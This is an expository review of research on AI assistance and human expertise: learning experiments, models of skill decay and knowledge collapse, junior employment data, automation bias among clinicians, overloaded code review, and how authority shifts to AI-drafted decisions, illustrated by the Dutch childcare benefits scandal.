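Some experiments find that AI help has no effect on later skill. Trattner describes one by Karny and colleagues (2024), in which AI helped people with a series of linked decisions while they had it but did not make them better or worse at the task afterwards.

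### Does it depend on who does the thinking?

The leading explanation for these conflicting results is that people learn when AI supports their thinking but not when it replaces it. Contractor and Reyes express this in a simple model where a student divides effort between research and writing, both of which build knowledge. An AI tutor makes each minute of research more productive. But if the AI can also write a good enough essay, the student's own work no longer improves the grade, so the student puts less effort into both activities. Overall, the student learns more with AI only if the gain from tutoring exceeds the loss from delegation.

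The ways people used AI in the experiments fit this account. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers and identified six patterns of AI use. Twelve programmers relied on the AI to write or fix their code, and their groups averaged 24% to 39% on the quiz. Another 12 asked about concepts or had the AI explain its code, and their groups averaged 65% to 86%, about as well as or better than the programmers without AI. Thinking mattered more than time or physical effort. Those who retyped the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it, and the lowest-scoring group was also the slowest, because its members kept asking the AI to check and fix their work.

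In Liu and colleagues' improved fractions experiment, people who mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems on their own, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who had the AI do the work submitted essays rated 1.5 standard deviations above the control group's, but the essays they wrote without AI a week later were no better than the control group's.

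However, all three teams let participants choose how to use the AI, and people who choose to ask for explanations may be more able or more interested to begin with.

Liu and colleagues' data contain a sign of this. The 37 people who had the assistant but said they hadn't used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group had relied on AI, so AI use can't explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that stronger or more motivated people chose to ignore the assistant. The same self-selection could explain some of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. Pretest scores did not differ significantly between these two groups, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could have missed real differences.

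The groups are also tiny. Shen and Tamkin's had between two and seven members, and a research assistant classified only seven of Contractor and Reyes's students as pure delegators. A language model labelling the same conversations put 18 students in that group.

Better evidence comes from experiments that randomised the type of help, as Bastani and colleagues did when they assigned some pupils the open chatbot and others the tutor. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including that one, that steered randomly chosen learners towards different uses of the same AI. In four of them, learners pushed to do more of the thinking scored higher on later tests. The gains were 0.18 standard deviations for Bastani and colleagues' tutor, 0.22 for written guidance on how to use AI, about 0.13 for a requirement to take notes and 0.78 for a structured sequence of prompts. In one of the other two,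 students learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the other, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not raise their exam scores.

So the design of the help can affect learning, which is a stronger claim than observing people's behaviour could support. It is less certain whether the design works by changing who does the thinking, because no experiment in Fan's review randomised the mental work itself. As Fan points out, researchers can assign someone a tool that gives hints, but they can't control whether that person does the thinking. A bored pupil can click through hints without reading them, and a curious one can check every line of a complete answer.

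Time and incentives may matter too. Contractor and Reyes gave every student 35 minutes, which most used in full, and rewarded correct answers with tickets in a cash lottery. Students with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching. Shen and Tamkin paid their programmers a flat fee and asked them to work as fast as they could. These conditions alone could lead the students to use AI to learn and the programmers to use it to finish. In ordinary coursework, students can stop when the assignment is done. Contractor and Reyes caution that their result does not mean widespread AI use will raise learning overall.

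The kind of material may also have made a difference. A clear explanation of gene editing can help someone answer factual questions about it an hour later. People mostly learn to solve fractions or debug code by doing it, so a good explanation is a poorer substitute for practice there.

### From a single session to years of training

Two large studies follow learners for much longer, but with weaker control over what caused the changes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by manipulating a plot on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. In separate placement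 tests, students also became faster at word problems, but only when unsupervised.

On supervised tests of whether students remembered the material, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, that drop in the odds would lower the share to about 53%. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval for the drop of 2% to 44%. The records also don't show who used AI, and the study times and test answers come from separate datasets. Still, an explanation that leaves out AI would have to account for why the change affected the problems that are easy to paste, and why unsupervised scores on them rose while supervised scores fell.

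Strömberg and colleagues (2026), whose work Trattner summarises, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for 30 months. After pupils adopted AI, their homework marks rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The estimate assumes that pupils who took up AI at different times would otherwise have progressed alike. Contractor and Reyes add that the fall in exam scores was concentrated among the pupils who finished their homework fastest. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on homework as non-users scored the same as them in exams, as one would expect if reduced practice caused the fall.

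School maths is very different from surgery or law. A radiologist's judgement develops over thousands of cases and years of correction by senior colleagues, which an hour-long experiment can't reproduce. Professional training may offer some protection, because trainees have supervisors, exams and strong reasons to learn, and someone who relies on AI in the first month has years to catch up. But the losses could also build up, because a trainee who skips the basics has less knowledge with which to judge the AI's output later, and so has more reason to accept it.

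The tools have also changed since most of these experiments. Shen and Tamkin's participants typed questions to a chat assistant based on GPT-4o and had to decide what to do with each answer. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents to reduce learning further because agents need far less human involvement, but their experiment did not include one.

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on interviews with 13 junior software developers, most of whom said they learned faster but less deeply with AI. Twelve had stopped asking senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to choose, and went to them only about matters such as business rules and system design. That may be a better use of the seniors' time, but it also gives them fewer chances to notice what a junior doesn't understand.

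Learners are unreliable judges of how much they have learned. Contractor and Reyes asked students in the control group how much AI would have raised their score on the second test. Their average guess was 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the actual effect. Students who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0 points, close to the actual figure.

A law firm that sees only AI-assisted drafts could overrate its juniors, just as a school could have overrated the pupils in Bastani and colleagues' experiment. None of these experiments followed trainees through to qualification, so it is not known how often trainees in the professions learn less than their assisted work suggests. The question also concerns only people who get a training post, and AI may reduce the number of junior jobs.

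## Why would a well-run organisation let expertise run down?

An organisation can know that AI use erodes skill and still decide that the gains are worth it. Suppose a tool raises an analyst's output by a tenth this year but lowers it slightly from the seventh year onwards. Many sensible managers would accept that trade-off. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models this choice mathematically, with a decision-maker who sets how heavily a worker uses AI and knows exactly how that will affect the worker's skill.

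### Output now, skill later

The worker has skill S and hands a share u of the work to AI, where 0 means no AI and 1 means full automation. Output at any moment is

(1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

The first part is what the worker produces unaided on the work they keep. The second part is the output from the work they hand over, which AI raises in two ways. α is the productivity the tool adds regardless of who uses it (this is not the α in Aghion and Tirole's model). β × S is the productivity that grows with the worker's skill, because an experienced lawyer gets more out of an AI draft if she can see what is wrong with it. γ represents diminishing returns, so each extra piece of work delegated adds less.

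Skill changes at the rate

dS/dt = κ × [S̄ × (1 − u) − S]

where S̄ is the worker's potential, the level they reach with constant unaided practice, and κ is the speed of learning and forgetting. If u stays fixed, skill settles at S̄ × (1 − u), so someone who delegates a quarter of the work ends up with three quarters of their potential. With κ at 0.3 a year, the value that Caosun and Aral mostly use, half of any change takes about 2.3 years.

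The decision-maker chooses u to maximise total future output, discounted at a rate δ per year. If δ is 0.1, output a year from now counts for about 10% less than output today.

### Why losing skill can pay

The simplest case is β = 1, in which output reduces to S + α × u − γ × u². Delegating slightly more work adds α − 2γu to output straight away. It also wears skill down at the rate κ × S̄. Each unit of lost skill costs one unit of output a year, but the effect fades at the rate κ and the decision-maker discounts it at the rate δ, so its total cost in today's terms is 1/(δ + κ). Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the best level of AI use:

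u = [α − S̄ × κ/(δ + κ)] / 2γ

But if the worker keeps delegating, the eventual loss is the full S̄ for each unit of u. The decision-maker counts only the fraction κ/(δ + κ) of that loss, which is three quarters when κ is 0.3 and δ is 0.1. Discounting removes the other quarter because skill fades slowly, so the loss comes late.

This is why output can end up below its level without AI. Long-run output is S̄ + (α − S̄) × u − γ × u², which exceeds the no-AI level only if α − S̄ is larger than γ × u. With S̄ set to 1, the decision-maker adopts AI once α passes 0.75, but adoption raises long-run output only once α passes 1.25. Between those values, adoption lowers long-run output, which Caosun and Aral call "steady-state loss".

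The width of that range is 2 × S̄ × δ/(δ + κ), so it disappears if the decision-maker doesn't discount the future. But nearly everyone does, for ordinary reasons such as interest rates and retirement. Warning people about skill loss wouldn't change the result, because the decision-maker in the model already knows about it.

Caosun and Aral show that a small amount of AI use lowers long-run output whenever its immediate benefit is positive but smaller than the eventual loss from declining skill. This result does not depend heavily on the exact formulas.

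### A worked example

The numbers are illustrative. For an analyst, S̄, α, β and γ equal 1 and κ is 0.3. She plans over a long career and discounts at 10% a year. Her manager expects to stay for about three years and discounts at 33%. Caosun and Aral use these discount rates for the two roles. Except for the delegated share and the years, the table's values are scaled so that the no-AI level is 100.

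| | No AI | Analyst decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work delegated | 0% | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| Output just after adoption | 100 | 110.9 | 119.3 |
| Long-run skill | 100 | 87.5 | 73.8 |
| Long-run output | 100 | 98.4 | 93.1 |
| Years until output falls below 100 | – | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Value of all output at the analyst's discount rate | 100 | 101.6 | 99.7 |

If the analyst decides for herself, she accepts a permanent loss of skill and slightly lower long-run output, because almost seven good years more than make up for them. The manager delegates twice as much as she does. After three years, when the manager may be moving to another job, output is still about 104, so the output figures don't yet show a problem.

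### How a short horizon turns the loss into a trap

The 99.7 in the last column illustrates what Caosun and Aral call the augmentation trap: over her career, the analyst is worse off than if nobody had adopted AI. In the model, this can happen only when someone with different interests decides for her, because she could always choose no AI herself. In this example, it happens once the manager's discount rate passes 30% a year.

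Impatience is only one reason a firm might let expertise run down. An analyst may value her skill because it lets her change employer or understand things for herself, but her firm has no reason to count those benefits. Caosun and Aral give the example of a software engineer, who will resist work that erodes her skill if she lives in a city with many employers but has less reason to in a company town.

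The model equates the analyst's welfare with her output, as if she were paid for it directly. An analyst on a fixed salary might lose nothing for years, while her employer would bear the loss. The conflict would then be between the manager and the firm's long-term shareholders, and Caosun and Aral also treat this conflict as a form of the trap. They suggest judging managers over longer periods, which works only if someone measures skill.

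### What separates the five regimes

Caosun and Aral sort uses of AI into five regimes, according to how much AI the decision-maker chooses and whether long-run output ends up higher or lower.

| Regime | AI use chosen | Long-run output against no AI | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Same | Plumbing, complex negotiations |
| II | Partial | Lower | Entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts |
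| III | Full automation | Lower | Customer service scripting |
| IV | Partial | Higher | Experienced doctors with diagnostic AI |
| V | Full automation | Higher | Data entry, standard letters |

Raising α moves a job from no AI to partial use and eventually to full automation. Under full automation, skill decays to zero and output settles at α − γ, so the outcome is good only if α − γ exceeds S̄. Raising β makes a good outcome more likely under partial use, because skill keeps its value when using the tool well depends on judgement. β depends partly on the workflow, so a programmer who checks and reshapes the AI's code has a higher β than one who accepts it unchanged, even with the same tool.

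The examples are guesses, since nobody has measured α for any of these jobs. The paper's attempt to classify nine existing experiments tests only who gains in the short run. The customer service example also fits poorly with the earlier finding that support agents kept some of their gains when the assistant went down.

β also determines who leans on AI most. Above 1, skilled workers use it more, lose some skill, and cut back, so people with the same potential end up at the same level. Below 1, less skilled workers use it more, which lowers their skill and gives them a reason to use it more still. If this feedback is strong enough, the workforce splits for good. In the published example, workers who start below a skill of about 1.67 fall to zero while those above it reach their full potential of 5. The 1.67 is what the usage formula gives for a decision-maker who puts no weight on future skill,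 so a more patient one would probably let fewer people slide.

### Learning from the best people in the profession

A single worker's skill can recover with practice, but a generation of experts is harder to replace because much of what they know is tacit. They can't fully write it down, and others learn it by working alongside them. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models a profession in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts.

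Each working expert needs several novices for routine tasks, and every novice ends up as skilled as the expert they worked for. The best experts therefore pass their skill on to several people at once, while the weakest find no novices and drop out. If each expert employs n novices, output grows by a factor of n^θ per period, where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

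Now suppose AI takes over an amount Δ of the novices' tasks. After t periods, output relative to a world without the change is

(m/h)^Δ × [n/(n − Δ)]^(1 − θ) × [(n − Δ)/n]^(θ × t)

where m and h are the productivity of machines and novices. The first factor is the gain from using better machines. The second is the output of extra experts who can now find novices to work for them. Both arrive at once. The last factor starts at 1 and shrinks every period, because fewer novices are learning from the best.

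In Ide's illustrative example, n falls from 1.7 to 1.2, machines are twice as productive as novices, and θ is 0.5. Output then jumps by 68%, but its growth drops from about 30% to 10% per period, and by the third period output is slightly lower than it would otherwise have been. The example's discount factor implies that each period lasts ten years. Output never stops growing, so anyone who looked only at the profession's own record would see steady progress.

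In this account, every novice keeps a job, but those the best experts no longer need move to weaker experts, so they learn less and later teach less.

The best experts let expertise run down because they don't receive the full value of the training they give. A novice would pay to stay with a very good mentor, but she has no savings and can't borrow, because a bank can't inspect or repossess what she learns. She can only compensate the mentor by working for very low wages, and automation reduces the value of her work. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

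The result reverses if AI frees enough of the experts' time. A partner who needs half as many juniors per case but can run three times as many cases trains more people than before. Automating tasks from which juniors learn nothing does no harm either. Ide thinks early evidence points more towards displacement, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked where displaced juniors go. Support for this part of the theory comes from other settings. For example, economists who entered a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

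### Shared knowledge that no single user maintains

Experts also learn from people they never meet, through published cases, manuals and answers to other people's questions. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens to this shared knowledge when AI gives everyone good personalised advice.

Their model separates general knowledge from knowledge of one's own situation. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a summary from the MIT centre that published the paper, gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how shares and government bonds work and how much risk she personally can bear. People usually learn both at the same time, and the general knowledge they gain can help everyone else.

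Suppose a doctor has a patient with a strange reaction to a drug. If she works out the cause herself, she helps the patient and may also publish something that other doctors can use. If an AI system gives her the right treatment, the patient does as well or better, and she has no reason to investigate. Her contribution to general knowledge would have been tiny, and most of its benefit would have gone to others. But when every doctor makes the same choice, general knowledge stops being renewed. General knowledge also makes individual effort more productive, so as it shrinks, people have even less reason to learn.

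This feedback can give the model two steady states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the economy can fall into the no-knowledge state from a wider range of starting positions. Past a certain accuracy, and if people cut their effort readily enough, the high-knowledge state disappears, leaving only the outcome that Acemoglu and colleagues call "knowledge collapse". Better sharing of what people discover has the opposite effect and always raises welfare in the model.

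Strangely, this implies that the best AI adviser is less accurate than it could be. Stone Center describes a policy of suspending AI agents while knowledge recovers and then permanently capping their accuracy. In medicine, this would give today's patients worse advice for the sake of future patients, based on a theoretical model.

The result that knowledge disappears completely depends on the assumption that only people produce it. In an extension where AI generates some new knowledge by itself, the stock falls but settles above zero. That version is probably closer to reality, since Acemoglu and colleagues themselves cite AI's role in designing proteins. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has identical cohorts that don't overlap, and argues that adding older people would change its results on stability. In Ide's model, generations do overlap, and knowledge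 grows more slowly instead of collapsing, as long as each expert still needs more than one novice.

The usual example is Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) reports that the site received more than 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014, 3,862 in December 2025 and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before chatbots, as search engines and documentation improved, and then accelerated. This shows that a shared source of knowledge can decline without anyone deciding that it should. It doesn't show how much knowledge was lost, because many of the missing questions may already have had answers.

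### What has happened to junior jobs

If firms are giving up on training, we would expect them to hire fewer beginners. The most detailed evidence comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025 and 2026), who analysed records from ADP, an American payroll company. According to Catrinescu's summary of their latest figures, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% between November 2022 and June 2026 in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%.

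Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. The decline was also limited to occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer people, and pay barely changed.

This pattern fits with AI replacing the work juniors used to do, but almost half of the 19% comes from growth in the comparison group. Some young people may have moved from exposed occupations to other occupations. That would still matter for the exposed professions, but it is a different problem from young people being out of work.

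Between them, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attribute most of young people's difficulties in the job market to the business cycle and a long-standing mismatch between the skills young people have and those employers want. Catrinescu reports that euro-area youth unemployment reached 15.1% in early 2026, which the ECB attributes to a cooling economy. The ECB also says that there isn't yet enough evidence to attribute the pattern to generative AI or remote work. The OECD finds that the role of language models "appears to be limited".

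These explanations don't directly contradict the payroll study, because they concern young people in general and other countries, while the study compares occupations in the United States. A slowdown could produce a gap that follows exposure to AI if it hit software and similar industries harder, but not if it hit all young workers equally. Ide notes that the 2025 estimate, a relative decline of 16%, holds after controlling for several trends of this sort.

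Other studies disagree with each other. Ide reports that Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a 9% fall in junior employment at firms adopting generative AI, relative to other firms, and no change in senior employment. Johnston and Makridis (2025) found gains in jobs and wages for younger workers, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that study's data may be too coarse. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found widespread chatbot use but little measurable effect on earnings.

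AI has probably contributed to the fall in junior hiring in the most exposed American occupations, but how much is uncertain. None of these studies measures skill, which depends on training as well as hiring. A profession could keep its expertise with a tenth fewer beginners if it trained them better, or lose much of it without cutting hiring if beginners had nothing to practise on. Some firms are also hiring for the long term. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure its supply of senior staff.

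### A projection for one firm

Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff and simulates it into the early 2050s. Juniors do work that someone has already turned into rules and examples, and seniors do the rest. AI is most useful on the juniors' work, so at first the firm needs fewer juniors. Over time, AI suppliers learn to cover more of the seniors' work, and juniors using AI take it over. But juniors become seniors only by practising unaided on work AI can't do.

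In the main scenario, the firm develops new seniors at 36% of its 2022 rate by 2035, and from 2032 it has fewer seniors than it needs. The lost output is only 1.5% of the firm's work in 2035 and 9% in 2050, while the wage bill is 21% lower in 2035. A manager looking at the accounts that year would see a large saving and hardly any cost.

These figures are conditional projections. The simulation puts the low point in junior employment in 2027, but that date follows from an adoption curve that Catrinescu imposed, so it is not a finding. The model also projects that by mid-2026 the firm will need 17% to 31% fewer seniors than in 2022, whereas the payroll data show senior employment flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes the mismatch to firms keeping staff and to growing demand, neither of which affects the number of seniors required in the model.

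The least certain parameter is how quickly the AI becomes able to make, without experts, the judgements they now make using it. A firm can speed this up by saving its seniors' corrections and training the AI on them. Nobody has measured the rate. If it is zero, as in the main scenario, the number of seniors has halved by 2051. At the highest rate Catrinescu tries, it has halved by 2034. The forecast for training new seniors varies less. Across the same range of rates, training falls to between 27% and 36% of its 2022 level. Most of that fall comes from juniors delegating their work, and comparatively little from AI covering more of it.

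### Which assumptions carry the results

All the results of Caosun and Aral's model depend on the assumption that using AI always reduces practice and therefore skill. They acknowledge that this rules out tools that teach. Several experiments described earlier found that people learned as much or more with AI, and in those cases the conflict between output now and skill later doesn't arise. The model also tracks only one skill, so it would treat a programmer who forgets some syntax but becomes better at designing systems as having only lost skill.

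No one has shown that skill fades in the way the equation describes, either. Catrinescu presents the Polish colonoscopy result as an example of this in practice, but the equation predicts a much smaller drop. At the κ of 0.2 that Catrinescu uses, a doctor who handed over all of her work for three months would lose about 5% of her skill. Detection in Poland fell by about a fifth among doctors who kept practising. Either skill fades far faster in colonoscopy than the simulation assumes, or something else caused most of the drop.

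Quick relearning makes the problem smaller. If κ rises from 0.3 to 1, half of any lost skill comes back in about eight months, and the range of α that produces a long-run loss shrinks from 0.75–1.25 to 0.91–1.09. This happens because κ governs forgetting as well as learning. Skill that returns quickly also fades quickly, so the harm appears early enough for even an impatient manager to take it into account. The analyst in the example would delegate less than 5% of her work. People who forget slowly and relearn fast might have little to worry about, but the model does not include them. It also assumes that practice alone restores skill, which is less plausible if those who could teach it have retired.

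Caosun and Aral hold AI quality fixed, but better AI would move many jobs out of the loss range. If α rises from 1 to 1.5 in the example, the analyst who decides for herself delegates 37.5% of her work, and her long-run output settles at about 105, above the level without AI. However, people may pay less attention as they get used to a tool, which lowers β and can push a good arrangement into the loss range even if the software stays the same.

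In this model, output recovers when the AI improves, but the analyst's skill does not. At an α of 1.5, skill falls to 62.5, lower than with the weaker tool. That is no problem for an organisation that needs only the output. But the model omits the value of being able to work through an outage or catch the AI's mistakes, so it understates the loss to an organisation that relies on the analyst for either.

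## How does authority move to AI while a human still signs?

People employed to catch an AI's mistakes need to be able to overrule it, and that takes more than skill. A radiologist who reads scans well may still sign a wrong report because the software's suggestion swayed her, she had too little time to look, the software left something out, or she expected trouble if she disagreed.

These pressures tend to accumulate. People learn to trust the recommendations, and output then grows beyond what they can check. The organisation starts relying on the system to prepare files and set defaults, so disagreeing takes effort and an explanation. Eventually it may let the AI act and ask for approval along the way. This order is a plausible reconstruction, because the evidence for each stage comes from a different workplace or laboratory.

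### How wrong advice affects a single reviewer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

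| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the catch rate. Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a real clinic could lead to healthy women having further tests.

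The gap between the columns overstates the harm relative to having no AI, because correct suggestions probably raised the scores in the first column. Sánchez adds that the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so in ordinary screening.

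A tool can also mislead readers by marking nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately chose a set of cases with many AI errors.

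In Aghion and Tirole's model, the boss loses effective authority when she doesn't study the projects herself. These readers did look at the images, but what the AI marked or missed affected what they found. A hospital that counts the scans its radiologists open would therefore overestimate how many independent opinions it is getting.

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias*, had 40 clinicians look for tears in 200 knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without AI. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI to automation bias, a figure that Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites as an example of human oversight failing. (The match with the 45.5% in the mammography table is a coincidence.)

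This figure is a share of the errors, so it doesn't measure how many there were. If clinicians made 100 errors alone and 40 with AI, about 18 of the 40 would come from automation bias, and patients would still be much better off with the tool. But those 18 matter if the hospital relies on its clinicians to catch the AI's mistakes.

Training does not reliably prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

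Doctors who received the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received the flawed set. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. These averages include three cases with no inserted errors, so the drop in the three cases with errors was probably about twice as large. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI.

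Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect without removing it. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

Explanations may not help clinicians much when an AI's predictions are biased. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. With explanations added, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

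People defer to other people in much the same way. Sánchez describes an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. But a mistaken colleague misleads only the people who ask her, while a widely used AI tool can give the same wrong suggestion in every hospital that has it.

Deference can also be sensible. Someone who always follows a tool more accurate than she is will make fewer errors than if she ignored it, but she won't catch any of the tool's errors.

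### More output than people can check

The clinicians in these experiments had a fixed number of cases, but in many workplaces AI also increases the amount of work people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) measured this at a software company with 802 developers, using records from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues usually review before it becomes part of the product.

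The company roughly reached the target in the tenth month, when it labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of human reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The total tripled, so these percentages understate how much unreviewed code there was. The table applies the reported shares to every 100 pull requests at the start, so its figures are approximate.

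| | Early 2025 | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A human reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A human approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

The number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some automatically.

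Automatic approval also changes formal authority, because the company has openly decided that nobody needs to sign. An authority shift in the strict sense is more likely in silent approvals, where a person still signs but may have relied on the AI's review.

A reviewer who leaves no comment may still have read the code, because a good change may not need one. But the median change also grew from 35 to 61 lines. Some evidence suggests that reviewers were still scrutinizing the code. After the mandate, AI-written pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. He and colleagues interpret the delay as a sign that reviewers had become the bottleneck.

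They found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are crude because they miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. But if quality did hold up, moving routine review to AI may have been a good decision. The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories, so other firms might get different results.

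Time pressure probably also makes automation bias worse. AuntMinnieEurope reports that the editorial published with the study of biased AI predictions warned of this.

### Whoever prepares the file

Even a reviewer with plenty of time can judge only what she sees. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese imperial history to explain how control of paperwork can become control of decisions. In 1380, the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself. This left more reports than one person could handle, so secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the proposal in red ink or write his own answer. According to the dynasty's official history, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

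An official can approve a draft in a moment, but to reject it she has to go back to the file and work out a better answer. Suppose a benefits official receives 40 files a day, each with a decision drafted by AI. Reading a draft takes her five minutes, and working through the original documents takes an hour. Reading all 40 drafts takes 200 minutes of her eight-hour day, which leaves time to work through four of the files. For the other 36, she sees only the draft, so she may notice if it contradicts itself, but she won't notice if a well-written draft doesn't account for a letter from the claimant.

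Whoever chooses which information reaches the decision-maker, and in what order, can also influence the decision. Emperors of the earlier Tang dynasty used court eunuchs to carry urgent military messages past a slow civil service. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without forging anything, because a famine report that arrived after he had approved a military campaign couldn't affect that approval.

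Niu compares this to retrieval, the step in which an AI system searches a collection of documents before it answers. A common method converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, then passes on only the few documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. The official sees those documents and cannot know what the system left out.

Niu worries that the system will treat dissenting legal theories and alternative diagnoses as too distant from the question and leave them out. This could happen, but Niu doesn't test it. A judgment that reaches the opposite conclusion often discusses the same issue in similar words, so the system might well rank it highly.

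Important information can also get lost as it passes between people who are all doing their jobs properly. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) calls this "qualification attrition". Suppose an analyst writes that a new supplier would save 8% if orders hold steady and the supplier's second factory opens on time. An AI system summarises the analysis and keeps both conditions in the last line. A manager then turns the summary into a slide that shows only the saving. The board has the authority to ask about the factory, but nothing on the slide gives it a reason to, so it approves the contract.

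Hill points out that a brief summary can preserve the important conditions and a long report can obscure them, so brevity isn't necessarily the problem. Making the AI explain itself wouldn't necessarily help, because the explanation can be lost at a later stage.

Organisations lost caveats in this way long before they had AI. Hill argues that AI adds speed and volume, and makes it easier to produce explanations that look complete. Several AI systems may also appear to confirm each other when they have all used the same data. The argument is theoretical, and an AI summary might keep more of the caveats than a hurried manager would. Researchers could test this by having AI systems and hurried managers summarise the same reports, then recording which caveats each summary keeps.

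In these cases, some authority moves to whoever chooses the documents the AI can search, writes its instructions or sets its default answer, so saying that authority moves to the AI is a simplification. That person may work for a supplier and never meet the official who signs.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Niu's main public-sector example is the Dutch tax authority, which used a risk-classification algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims. The algorithm treated characteristics such as dual nationality as signs of risk. If it classified a claimant as high risk, the authority moved the case into strict enforcement and debt collection.

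Case officers kept formal authority to review individual files, but Niu writes that in practice the classification created a presumption of guilt that was impossible to overcome within the administration. A parliamentary committee concluded in 2020 that the affair was an unprecedented injustice and that the authorities had violated principles of the rule of law.

Automation bias alone doesn't explain this. The classification determined which process a family entered, and that process gave little weight to evidence in the family's favour. An officer could therefore believe a claimant was honest and still be unable to change the outcome. On Niu's account, the officers had formal but not effective authority, though Niu gives no figures for how often they tried to overturn a classification or how often they succeeded.

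Some of the authority that the case officers lost went to the officials who designed the process rather than to the algorithm, because people had chosen the risk indicators and decided what would happen to families classified as high risk. Given the committee's findings, the system was not compliant, but a lawful and accurate one could leave officers in the same position if the process gave them no practical way to disagree.

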